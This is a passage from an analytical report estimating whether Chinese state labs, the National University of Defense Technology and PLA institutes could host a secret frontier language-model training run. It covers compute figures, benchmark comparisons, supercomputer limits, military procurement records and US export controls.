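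Alibaba had already done most of the computation behind the model. It trained Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8×10^24 operations. The laboratory's two rounds of training bring the total to about 6.2×10^24, so the laboratory contributed roughly a quarter. For Atria Dawn, the parent model probably accounts for an even larger share. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, its first model with 744 billion parameters, which implies about 6.8×10^24 operations before the Shanghai developers began.

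So the laboratory has worked with very large models without paying to pretrain one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' parameters, it would have to pretrain its own models or keep using old ones.

### What the laboratory adds

Continued pretraining requires some of the skills of a full run. During the text stage of Intern-S1, the model's error never jumped suddenly. The final error was between 1.17 and 1.18, close to the 1.16 or so the team had predicted from smaller experiments. Engineers can use such predictions to tell early whether something has gone wrong in an expensive run. But the team started with a model that Alibaba had already stabilised, which is easier than starting from random weights.

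The laboratory does more original work in reinforcement learning. For Intern-S2, the team first trained the model on good example answers. It then made two specialist versions of that model, one for reasoning and one for agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Finally, it merged them by distillation, with a third copy writing answers and the relevant specialist scoring every token. The team considered using many narrower specialists but found that they took a lot of resources and added little benefit.

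Much of the engineering keeps chips from sitting idle. A few very long answers can hold up a whole batch, so the system pauses them once enough others have finished, uses the same chips to update the model, then resumes the unfinished answers. The team also had a small model draft the next four tokens for the large one to check, which doubled the speed of generating answers and made the whole reinforcement-learning process 1.7 times faster.

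This stage was probably small compared with pretraining, although the team gives no total. Each batch in the reasoning stage has 8,192 answers of up to 65,536 tokens. At 17 billion active parameters and 8 operations per active parameter for each token (2 to generate it and 6 to train on it), a batch of maximum-length answers would take about 7×10^19 operations, and a thousand such batches about 7×10^22. That is less than a tenth of the continued pretraining for Intern-S1-Pro, though it excludes the agentic stage.

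Anyone could also have obtained most of the practice tasks. The team drew on public collections containing about 215,000 programming and command-line tasks, including 80,000 from Nvidia, and generated others from instructions that users of AI agents had shared online. Developers working on a secret project could download the same collections without giving a reason.

### How the models compare with those of companies

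Shanghai AI Lab's models have usually been close in general ability to the best Chinese company models of their time. The table shows some results from the lab's own comparisons. The Intern-S1 scores come from the *Intern-S1* model card and the others from the technical reports.

| Laboratory model | Benchmark | Score | Best Chinese company model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 (2025) | GPQA, graduate-level science | 77.3 | 80.6 (DeepSeek-R1) |
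| Intern-S1 (2025) | ChemBench, chemistry | 83.4 | 75.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Intern-S1-Pro (early 2026) | AIME 2025, mathematics | 93.1 | 96.1 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Intern-S1-Pro (early 2026) | LiveCodeBench, programming | 74.3 | 85.0 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B (August 2026) | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 89.8 | 87.8 (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B (August 2026) | ResearchClawBench, automated research | 18.4 | 23.4 (GLM-5.2) |
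| Atria Dawn Preview (September 2026) | BrowseComp, web research | 92.5 | 91.2 (Kimi K3) |
| Atria Dawn Preview (September 2026) | SWE-bench Pro, software engineering | 59.6 | 65.1 (Qwen 3.8 Max) |

The August comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which had come out in July, and this makes Intern-S2 look a little better. The September comparison is a better test. On 7 of its 16 benchmarks, Atria Dawn beat every Chinese company model that had a score, and on the other 9 at least one of them beat it. It did well at searching the web, using tools and finding software vulnerabilities, but was weaker on long professional tasks and programming. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, it scored 78.3, compared with 85.4 for GLM 5.3, a newer model from the company that supplied Atria Dawn's base model.

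The laboratory's biggest leads are in specialised science. On Biology-Instructions, a set of tasks about DNA, RNA and protein sequences, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.7. Model size explains little of this gap. The 35-billion-parameter Mobius model scored 51.4, while Qwen3.5-35B, the model it was built from, scored 3.8. The Intern-S1-Pro team had trained on the dataset behind this benchmark, so the scores mainly reflect the effect of training on relevant data.

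That may be the more useful result for unreleased training. Mobius needed only about 1.8×10^22 operations of continued pretraining, plus later training, to go from almost no ability in this field to beating every company model in the August comparison. A host with private data in a military or intelligence field might get a similar improvement there, at least on narrow tasks with clear answers. It would not get a frontier model that way, since Mobius scored only a few points above the model it came from on broad tests.

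### Chips and machines

The best public description of the laboratory's own computers is a few years old. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) covers six months of jobs from 2023 on two of the laboratory's clusters, which had a total of 4,704 Nvidia A100 cards. Each card had a peak of 3.12×10^14 operations per second, which gives a total of about 1.5 EFLOPS. At 30% utilisation, the cards could have performed 3.4×10^24 operations in 90 days, a little more than Kimi K2 needed. Reaching 10^25 would have taken nearly nine months with no other jobs running.

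The laboratory therefore had at least several times as much computing power in 2023 as any of its known training runs since then required, so its published models do not show the limit of what it could train. It has probably bought or borrowed newer machines as well.

Intern-S1 almost certainly ran on such newer machines. Its developers used FlashAttention-3 and another piece of software that relies on a memory feature of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. There is no public information on how many chips they used or who owned them.

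The laboratory emphasised Chinese hardware when it released Intern-S1-Pro. Its release statement, *Towards AI4S 2.0*, describes joint development with Huawei's Ascend ecosystem from the first stage of design, and some adaptation for chips from the Shanghai company Muxi (MetaX). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) also mentions domestic computing power. Neither document states that all the training took place on Chinese chips or gives the number of accelerator cards used.

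Ascends may not have done all of the training. During reinforcement learning, the Intern-S1-Pro team stored the experts as 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that Nvidia's Hopper chips support but the Ascend 910C apparently does not (see the discussion of Cloud Brain III). The team may have used Nvidia chips for this stage and Ascends for others, or a newer Chinese chip that supports the format. The Intern-S2 work also uses this format. If the laboratory still depends on Nvidia for reinforcement learning, the export controls would affect a larger programme there more directly than one at Peng Cheng.

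The laboratory has also published a version of Atria Dawn for Ascend chips. That version uses 8-bit numbers to reduce the computing resources needed to run the finished model, so it is not evidence of which chips were used for training.

Shanghai has much more computing power than the laboratory owns. SenseTime opened a large AI data centre in the city's Lingang area in 2022, and China Telecom opened a cluster there in 2024 with room for about 10,000 Chinese-made cards. The city government set a target of 100 EFLOPS of AI computing power by the end of 2025. The low end of the lower bar, 5 EFLOPS, would be 5% of that. But the target covers many owners, sites and types of chip, and a training run needs its share in one place.

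No public agreement seems to show how much of this capacity the laboratory rents or receives from the city. This is the biggest gap in the case for Shanghai as a host. But the city could quickly assign the laboratory a suitable cluster if one were free, since it already backs the laboratory, whose engineers know both Nvidia and Ascend hardware.

### What the laboratory publishes

Shanghai AI Lab normally releases its models publicly. In September 2026, its *Intern Large Models* page listed 130 models and 26 datasets for download. The laboratory also publishes the software it uses to train, run and test its models, and allows free commercial use of Intern-S1. According to the release statement for Intern-S1-Pro, users had downloaded the original Intern-S1 more than 410,000 times by February 2026.

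The main Intern-S2 model is available as a download and as an online service. Shanghai AI Lab's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* model card includes instructions for connecting it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is much less open about its hardware than about its models. Outsiders can download Intern-S1-Pro, which has nearly a trillion parameters, but can't find out how many chips it was trained on, how long the run took or what else was running at the time. The laboratory's many releases show that it is willing to publish, but they are only weak evidence that it publishes everything. It could use the same software and open base models to train an internal version on different data.

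The Atria Dawn project offers an unusual look at daily work on such a model. Its developers analysed 769 task records from 56 participants, who used AI in 96.5% of the tasks with a clear answer. Many participants ran Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in modes that let the tool act without asking permission each time. If these tools used American models, parts of the project's code and logs passed through American companies' servers. The developers could instead have connected the tools to Chinese models, as the Intern-S2 instructions show, and a secret project would have a strong reason to do so.

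### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab's best-documented language model is GeoGPT, an assistant for earth scientists. The laboratory developed it as part of Deep-time Digital Earth, an international programme to combine geological data. For the open versions, Zhejiang Lab also started with other developers' models, Llama 3.1 70B from the American company Meta and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba.

All of Qwen2.5-72B's roughly 72 billion parameters are active. No reliable figure exists for how many tokens Zhejiang Lab added. If it used 100 billion, a generous amount for one scientific field, the added training took about 4×10^22 operations. Intern-S1-Pro took about 18 times as much, and the bottom of the lower bar is about 230 times as high.

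Zhejiang Lab also has a broader science foundation model and an astronomy system called OneAstronomy. There are no reliable figures for their parameters, tokens or training chips, so their compute can't be estimated. The 72-billion-parameter GeoGPT is the largest Zhejiang Lab model whose size is well established, though the science foundation model may be larger.

Zhejiang Lab also has data centres on the ground in Hangzhou, but again there seems to be no reliable public figure for their AI computing speed, and no published training run from which to estimate it. Its researchers have used very large state-owned computers elsewhere. In 2021, a team that included Zhejiang Lab won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway supercomputer with about 42 million processor cores. The team had access to rare hardware and the skill to use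 it. But simulating a quantum circuit is a different kind of job from training a language model, and having a shared supercomputer for a few hours is far less than having one for three months.

Zhejiang Lab's most famous computer is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites that process images and other data in orbit so that less has to be sent to the ground. The lab and the satellite company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites in May 2025. Each can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second, and the 12 together have a stated speed of 5 POPS (5×10^15 operations per second). The satellites carry an AI model with 8 billion parameters.

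This is a lot of computing power for satellites but very little for training. POPS usually refers to 8-bit calculations. If so, the first 12 satellites together equal three or four H800 cards at the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu assume. The full constellation is supposed to reach 1,000 POPS, which would equal about 670 cards, far below the 5,000 that a run at the lower bar requires.

The laser links between the satellites are an even bigger obstacle. They carry up to 100 gigabits per second, while an H800 exchanges data with other GPUs in the same server about 30 times faster. In a training run, the satellites would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. The constellation could run a finished model for a military or civilian user, but training would have to happen on the ground.

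### How far apart the two laboratories are

The published work of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab only partly supports describing the first as a developer of frontier models and the second as a user of AI for science. Shanghai's Intern-S models are also science models, and both laboratories start from models that companies trained. Zhejiang Lab has released GeoGPT's parameters, so both laboratories have released models openly.

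The two laboratories differ mainly in experience. Shanghai's engineers have continued the pretraining of a trillion-parameter model, run reinforcement learning on it, and produced a new flagship about every six months. There is no comparable record for Zhejiang Lab, whose largest well-documented model is less than a tenth of the size. Some of that difference may be due to missing information, but a laboratory that had trained a much bigger model for open scientific use would normally tell scientists about it.

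If a funder wanted an unreleased model nearly as good as the best open Chinese ones, Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably start with the machines and software it has now. Training from scratch at the lower bar would require a run about ten times larger than any the lab is known to have done, and a reserved cluster that nobody has publicly assigned to it. Zhejiang Lab would need such a cluster too, and probably a team from a company to run it.

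## The National University of Defense Technology and other PLA institutes

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) has designed several of the world's fastest supercomputers, and as a military university it has less reason than the civilian laboratories to publish its work. But its best-known machines are in civilian computing centres and suit scientific simulation better than language-model training. The public language-model research from NUDT and other PLA institutes mostly tests or adapts models that companies trained. Military purchasing records show a similar pattern, though they leave out classified projects.

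### Who controls the Tianhe machines

NUDT trains officers and engineers for the PLA, but its best-known products are the Tianhe ("Milky Way") supercomputers. According to NUDT, Tianhe-1 became China's first petaflop machine in September 2009, and Tianhe-1A topped the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2010 with a peak of 4.7 PFLOPS. Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, took first place in 2013. The Next Platform, a high-end computing news site, gives its peak as 54.9 PFLOPS.

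Tianhe-1A went to the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin and Tianhe-2 to the one in Guangzhou. NUDT helped found both centres, which also sell computing time to outside users. The Next Platform quotes a 2023 procurement notice from a buyer who wanted 360,000 node-hours to test wind-simulation software on the MT-3000, the processor in the newer Tianhe machines. That is about 167 nodes (individual computers in the cluster) running for 90 days. The buyer planned to skip competitive bidding because only the Tianjin centre could offer the processor.

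NUDT knows the hardware better than anyone and probably has influence at the centres, but it can't use their machines as if it owned them. For a three-month training run, a centre would have to turn other customers away, as Peng Cheng Laboratory would with Cloud Brain III. NUDT presumably also has test systems in Changsha, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for their speed.

The Guangzhou centre unveiled its newest Tianhe supercomputer, Tianhe Xingyi, in December 2023. China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023) lists large-model training among its intended uses. DCD's *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* reports that it has about twice the performance of Tianhe-2 and that the announcement mentioned ordinary processors but no accelerators. Lockwood's *Tianhe-3* instead describes an "exascale-class" machine with an unknown number of MT-3000s, and reports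 that the centre upgraded it in 2025 without publishing details.

The two accounts of the chip are compatible because the MT-3000 has accelerator cores and ordinary processor cores on the same chip. The speeds are harder to reconcile, because Tianhe-2 had a peak of about 100 PFLOPS after an upgrade in 2018. Twice that would be about 0.2 EFLOPS, while an exascale machine has at least 1 EFLOPS.

### Why a fast supercomputer can be slow at training

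Supercomputer speeds usually refer to arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. In a weather or physics simulation, small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, so researchers need the extra precision. Language models train well with 16-bit numbers, and AI chips have special units for multiplying large blocks of them. Nvidia's H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit. A processor without such units is typically only four times as fast, because it fits four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number.

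The MT-3000's main weakness is its memory. Each processor can read only about 120 gigabytes per second from main memory, compared with 900 for Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Beihang University in Beijing got Meta's Llama models to run on the MT-3000.

The paper includes a calculation of what this does to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. The chip has four accelerator clusters. Each can perform 4.05×10^12 operations per second with 32-bit numbers and read 3×10^10 bytes per second. To stay busy, a cluster must therefore perform

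4.05×10^12 ÷ 3×10^10 = 135 operations per byte.

Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes M×K×N operations, counting each multiply-add as one. It moves 4(MK + KN + MN) bytes, at four bytes per 32-bit number. Larger blocks give more operations per byte, but they must fit in the small memories beside the cores. The best block size the team found for a simple version was M = 128, K = 128 and N = 768, which gives about 14.8 operations per byte. At that ratio, a cluster would reach only 11% of its peak and spend the rest of its time waiting for data.

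Lu and colleagues worked around much of this by hand. They kept larger blocks in a 6-megabyte memory that the whole cluster shares, sent each block of model weights to all the cores at once, and moved data while the cores were calculating. They wrote the innermost steps in assembly language because the compiler's version was too slow. Their best 16-bit routines reached 70% of a cluster's peak performance.

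With hardware of about equal theoretical speed, their software ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model 62 to 73% faster than two V100S cards running DeepSpeed, a common software package. The result is impressive, but it takes many processors to match the GPUs' theoretical speed. If halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, an MT-3000 has a 16-bit peak of about 32 TFLOPS, or 65 if the paper's figure counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. An H800 is 15 to 30 times as fast. The smallest cluster at the lower bar, 5 EFLOPS, would need roughly 75,000 to 150,000 MT-3000s.

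The work also covers only running a finished model. Pretraining would be easier in one respect, because the chip can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens at once. Reinforcement learning would be harder, because the chip must reread the weights for every token the model generates. A conventional 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so reading it once at 120 gigabytes per second takes more than a second. Splitting the model across many processors reduces this time but adds communication between them.

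The network is probably a smaller problem, as NUDT has long designed its own networks. But a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens back and forth across the machine, while many simulations mainly exchange data between neighbouring regions. Software is a bigger gap. Lu and colleagues report that users of the new Tianhe system still mostly run scientific programs, such as molecular simulations, and that deep learning leaves much of the system's hardware idle.

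None of this rules out supercomputers in general. LineShine, which topped the TOP500 in 2026, has no GPUs either, but Sun Yat-sen University (SYSU), which led the project, says the machine's processors contain matrix units for AI. They also have high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reports that LineShine reached an actual speed of 1.54 EFLOPS in 16-bit while training a 6.3-billion-parameter model for compressing satellite data.

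The table compares what these machines could do in 90 days. The entry for Tianhe Xingyi is based on an assumed 16-bit peak of four times its 64-bit peak.

| Machine | Speed in 16-bit | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe Xingyi, if twice as fast as Tianhe-2 | 0.8 EFLOPS peak | 30% | 1.9×10^24 |
| Tianhe Xingyi, if it has 1 EFLOPS in 64-bit | 4 EFLOPS peak | 10% | 3.1×10^24 |
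| Same | 4 EFLOPS peak | 30% | 9.3×10^24 |
| LineShine | 1.54 EFLOPS achieved | already included | 1.2×10^25 |

LineShine would just reach the lower threshold if it could sustain that speed on a much larger language model. Tianhe Xingyi would fall just short of it, even at the higher speed and with Huawei's 30% utilisation, though the 2025 upgrade may have changed that.

### Models trained on Tianhe systems

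The Tianjin centre presented a language model called Tianhe Tianyuan in May 2023. *China uses supercomputer for AI training amid US curbs on Nvidia chips* (Ma and Yang, 2024) reports that the centre developed it in-house with its own computing power. The centre has worked with hospitals, customs offices, a port and the police to apply the model, for example in a system that helps doctors assess diseases. The model's size and training data are not public, so there is no way to estimate its compute.

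The same article quotes Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose team trained Llama 7B and Baichuan 7B on a Chinese-designed supercomputer. Zheng reported results similar to those on Nvidia chips at a sixth of the rental cost. The article doesn't name the machine or give the length of the runs. Meta trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on about a trillion tokens, so repeating that training in full would take about 4×10^22 operations, or 0.4% of the low end of the lower bar.

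Those examples are more than two years old, and no later language model trained on a Tianhe system has become widely known. The centres may have trained some for their customers without publishing details. But both centres have advertised the machines' usefulness for AI, and a strong general-purpose model would have been good publicity.

### What NUDT publishes about language models

NUDT has researchers who understand large-scale training. In 2022 a group there published Merak, software that automatically divides the training of a large model among many GPUs. They tested it on 64 GPUs with models of up to 20 billion parameters, and found it up to 1.6 times as fast as the best existing software. A frontier run would need this kind of skill, but 64 GPUs is about 1% of the smallest cluster that could reach the lower bar.

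More recent examples are about using models. NUDT's *高地喜讯（18）* (2025) announces that three papers from its computer college won distinguished-paper awards at the International Conference on Software Engineering. One presents a test of how well language models write code in realistic projects. The test is designed so that the models can't have seen the answers in training.

Several NUDT papers from 2025 discuss DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes one about military command from the university's College of Information and Communication. That paper states that DeepSeek used about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class. Another, from the College of Electronic Countermeasures, proposes using DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data into a picture of the electromagnetic environment. Based on the descriptions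 by Cheung and Lau, whose report was published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, neither paper involves training a new model.

Some of the military writing about DeepSeek is also technically unreliable. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who considered DeepSeek-R1 too big for small drones and recommended the "more compact" V3. The two models have the same number of parameters, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The mistake may have been introduced in a summary of the paper, and it comes from a different institution, so it isn't evidence of weakness among NUDT's computer scientists. It does suggest that the PLA has much more enthusiasm for language models than experience in building them.

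These papers are a small sample of a large university's work, and a military university would be very unlikely to describe a secret training run in open conference papers. They do show that NUDT's language model research includes a lot of ordinary applied work that needs little computing power.

### The Academy of Military Sciences and other institutes

The best-known military language model from China is ChatBIT, an adaptation of Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that ChatBIT's six developers included researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records.

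That is a tiny amount of training. At a generous 1,000 tokens per record, one pass through the data would take

6 × 1.3×10^10 × 10^8 ≈ 8×10^18 operations.

A single H800 at 25% utilisation could do that in about nine hours. The lower bar starts more than a million times higher.

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) compares ChatBIT with Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built from another Llama model for US military users. It also suggests that later versions of ChatBIT could use Alibaba's Qwen. The comparison makes ChatBIT look less like a sign of Chinese weakness. Adapting an existing model is cheap and quick, and the US military does it too, despite having far better access to computing power.

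Foreign analysts have long identified the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi as a PLA signals-intelligence institute. It helped create the Sunway supercomputers but seems to have no publicly known language model of its own. However, a Tsinghua-led team used the new Sunway machine, on which Zhejiang Lab's partners simulated a quantum circuit, for an experiment called BaGuaLu, published in 2022. BaGuaLu trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters at slightly more than 1 EFLOPS.

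Ninety days at that speed would give about 7.8×10^24 operations, not far below the lower bar. BaGuaLu demonstrated speed but did not train the model to completion. It is still the strongest evidence that a machine with military roots could handle a large training run, stronger than anything known about Tianhe. As with Tianhe, designing the computer doesn't give the institute free use of it.

Little is known about model training at the PLA's information and cyber institutes. Their public hardware purchases suggest other uses. WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, found that a Cyberspace Force unit sought servers with A100-class GPUs in January 2024 and required them to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Another cyber unit bought A100 and A800 cards together with American-made network security equipment, which WireScreen interprets as parts of a range for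 practising attacks. GPUs have many uses, so buying them is not in itself evidence of AI training.

### What the PLA buys

The most detailed study of the PLA's AI suppliers is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It analyses 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Each notice lists the winner, up to three bidders and, in about three quarters of cases, the price.

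The team searched for notices using Chinese keywords, then classified each candidate twice, once by checking its title against a longer keyword list and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The language model also extracted the names and prices, and the team checked a sample by hand. The "AI-related" category includes drones, virtual reality and data collection, so the totals overstate what the PLA spent on AI models.

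The team found 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners. It looked more closely at the 338 winners with at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations. The table's contract count for state-owned companies is an estimate based on the total and average values of their contracts.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
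| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Long-standing partners of the military won the most contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, won 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties that includes Beihang, together won 114. Among the companies without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010.

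McFaul and colleagues also found that all three types of supplier won slightly more than 60% of the contracts they bid for, which suggests that state-owned companies had no great advantage. I would not put much weight on this comparison.

The 338 suppliers are in the sample because they won at least twice, which raises every group's success rate. The notices also leave out bidders below the top three.

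The study also has larger gaps. It includes no classified contracts and is missing some notices from early 2023, and the ownership of many companies is unclear. The award notices also contain less technical detail than the requests that came before them.

### Training runs or ready-made models

The CSET search should have caught a public contract for a training cluster, because its keywords included "large model", "model training", "distributed training" and "dedicated chip". None of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe is for pretraining a large language model, and the prices are far too low for one. The largest contract they describe was worth $5.1 million, for a big-data system, and the notices with prices average about $256,000. At roughly $30,000 per card, 5,000 H800-class cards would cost $150 million, more than a quarter of the $535.5 million total for all notices with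 prices.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests to suppliers from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. A frontier programme could hardly fit that schedule, since the final training run alone might take three months.

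Many later requests name the model the buyer wants. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate texts, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack". Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents from six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools, and private companies won most of the contracts.

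The PLA also buys computing power directly, sometimes enough to train on. In May 2025 a military research laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s for work with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to help model radar and infrared signatures. According to WireScreen, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a framework agreement worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for GPU time from the computing company Paratera. The hardware stays in a commercial data centre, and military users submit jobs to it.

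The table converts these purchases into training compute, assuming H800-class speed, 25% utilisation and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per card-hour.

| Purchase | Possible training compute (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, used for 90 days | 3×10^22 | Intern-S2-Mobius, large version: 1.8×10^22 |
| Average CSET contract, if spent entirely on GPU time | 0.8 to 1.5×10^23 | Intern-S1-Pro: 7.9×10^23 |
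| Paratera agreement, if spent on a single run | 0.8 to 1.7×10^24 | Kimi K2: 3×10^24 |
| Lower bar | 1 to 4×10^25 | largest known Chinese company runs |

So the records show more than the use of finished models. Sixteen H100s would be enough for the kind of narrow scientific training that greatly improved Mobius, and the Paratera agreement could in principle cover as much continued pretraining as Shanghai AI Laboratory gave its trillion-parameter model. But many users probably share that agreement, and some of their jobs will be unrelated to language models.

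Small purchases could also add up. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, traced restricted Nvidia GPUs through more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and 374 companies, but these cards went to many separate buyers rather than into one large cluster. Cheung and Lau describe one supplier, 100 Trust, with military contracts for Chinese AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan, which would buy hundreds of cards rather than thousands.

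### Two readings of the silence

No PLA institute has announced a frontier model, and none is publicly known to have pretrained a language model near the lower bar. One explanation is that no such programme exists. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA can use those models without paying to train them, and its units repeatedly request them by name.

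However, the unit requests are weaker evidence than they look, because a team building a cyber range in Anhui might ask for DeepSeek even if a secret model existed in Changsha or Beijing. The team would not necessarily have access to that model, or even know about it.

The other explanation is that the programme is classified. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among their 9,000 documents, although the PLA buys warships, aircraft and missiles. Its largest and most sensitive projects must therefore go through other channels, and a secret training cluster could too. The Central Military Commission could also order NUDT to do the training without a public contract. Outside researchers may now find such work harder to detect, since the requests that CSET collected are no longer online.

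The silence is about equally consistent with a secret programme and with no programme, so any judgement has to rest on other evidence. For a run at the lower bar, that evidence suggests there is no programme, because NUDT's known machines are poorly suited to one, its published training experiments are small, and a good alternative is available for free. A classified programme of continued pretraining is much more plausible. The PLA has openly bought enough computing power for a small one, and it has military data that no company could use.

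## Chip supply and shared state clusters

A host can buy chips for a large cluster of its own, or the state can allot it time on one that someone else runs. American export controls make Nvidia chips hard to buy, especially for military institutions, but they affect Chinese chips only indirectly and have even less effect on who gets time on a Chinese machine. The largest state cluster with a known card count is Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, and about a fifth of it would probably match the first 10 EFLOPS of Cloud Brain III.

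### Which institutions are on the Entity List

American suppliers need a licence to export to any organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. NUDT has been on it since February 2015, when the department also added the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In June 2019 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four aliases to NUDT's entry. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, describes the five entries added the same day: the computer maker Sugon, three companies from the chip designer Hygon's group, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. BIS called Sugon, Jiangnan and NUDT the three leaders of China's work on exascale computers.

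The U.S. Department of Commerce added seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies to its Entity List in April 2021. *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) names the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and three chip companies, including Phytium.

Peng Cheng Laboratory has been on the US Entity List since 6 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses it and six other Chinese organisations of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support military modernisation. It also links them to hypersonic weapons, software for modelling weapons damage, and military-civil fusion. It gives these reasons for the group as a whole, so it isn't clear which apply to Peng Cheng.

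The status of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab is uncertain. Neither is among the organisations named here, but BIS adds Chinese organisations several times a year and often uses unfamiliar names. Peng Cheng's entry, for example, has five aliases, including "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology".

A civilian research role does not protect a laboratory from export controls. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit institute, to its export control list. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* reports that the academy called the listing a mistake and demanded to be removed.

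| Institution | Entity List status |
|---|---|
| NUDT | added February 2015, aliases added June 2019 |
| National supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | added February 2015 |
| Sugon, Hygon companies, Jiangnan Institute | added June 2019 |
| National supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | added April 2021 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | added January 2025 |
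| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab | uncertain |

Absence from the list is also a poor guide to what American officials think of an institution. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. As of June 2026, the Trump administration had not added them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

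### What a listing blocks

BIS requires a licence to supply Peng Cheng with anything subject to US export rules, and presumes that it will refuse applications. The rules also cover some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and sales between Chinese organisations. A dealer in Shenzhen would therefore need a US licence to sell Peng Cheng an Nvidia H100, although US officials have little power to enforce this inside China.

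A civilian laboratory that is not on the list has somewhat better prospects, because President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. If Shanghai AI Laboratory is not on the list, it could at least try to become an approved customer, while NUDT could hardly expect approval. An unlisted laboratory still needs a licence for Nvidia's most advanced chips, and eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, the official online text of the rules, has separate restrictions on military users and on certain supercomputers, whoever owns them.

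The controls affect these hosts mainly through their suppliers. Listing a host doesn't stop Huawei from selling Ascends to Peng Cheng, Sugon from giving NUDT time on a Chinese-built machine, or anyone from downloading DeepSeek's published models. But Huawei and Hygon are on the list too, and Chinese chip factories have trouble getting the best foreign manufacturing equipment. CXMT's absence from the list matters because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and CXMT is one of the few Chinese companies that might supply it.

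The Shenzhen supercomputing centre shows that placement on the US Entity List can achieve little on its own. The centre's LineShine system leads the TOP500 ranking. Its hardware development began in 2023, two years after the centre was listed, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The processors are a custom Chinese design, but their manufacturer is unknown, so it isn't certain that a Chinese factory made them.

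### Restricted Nvidia chips

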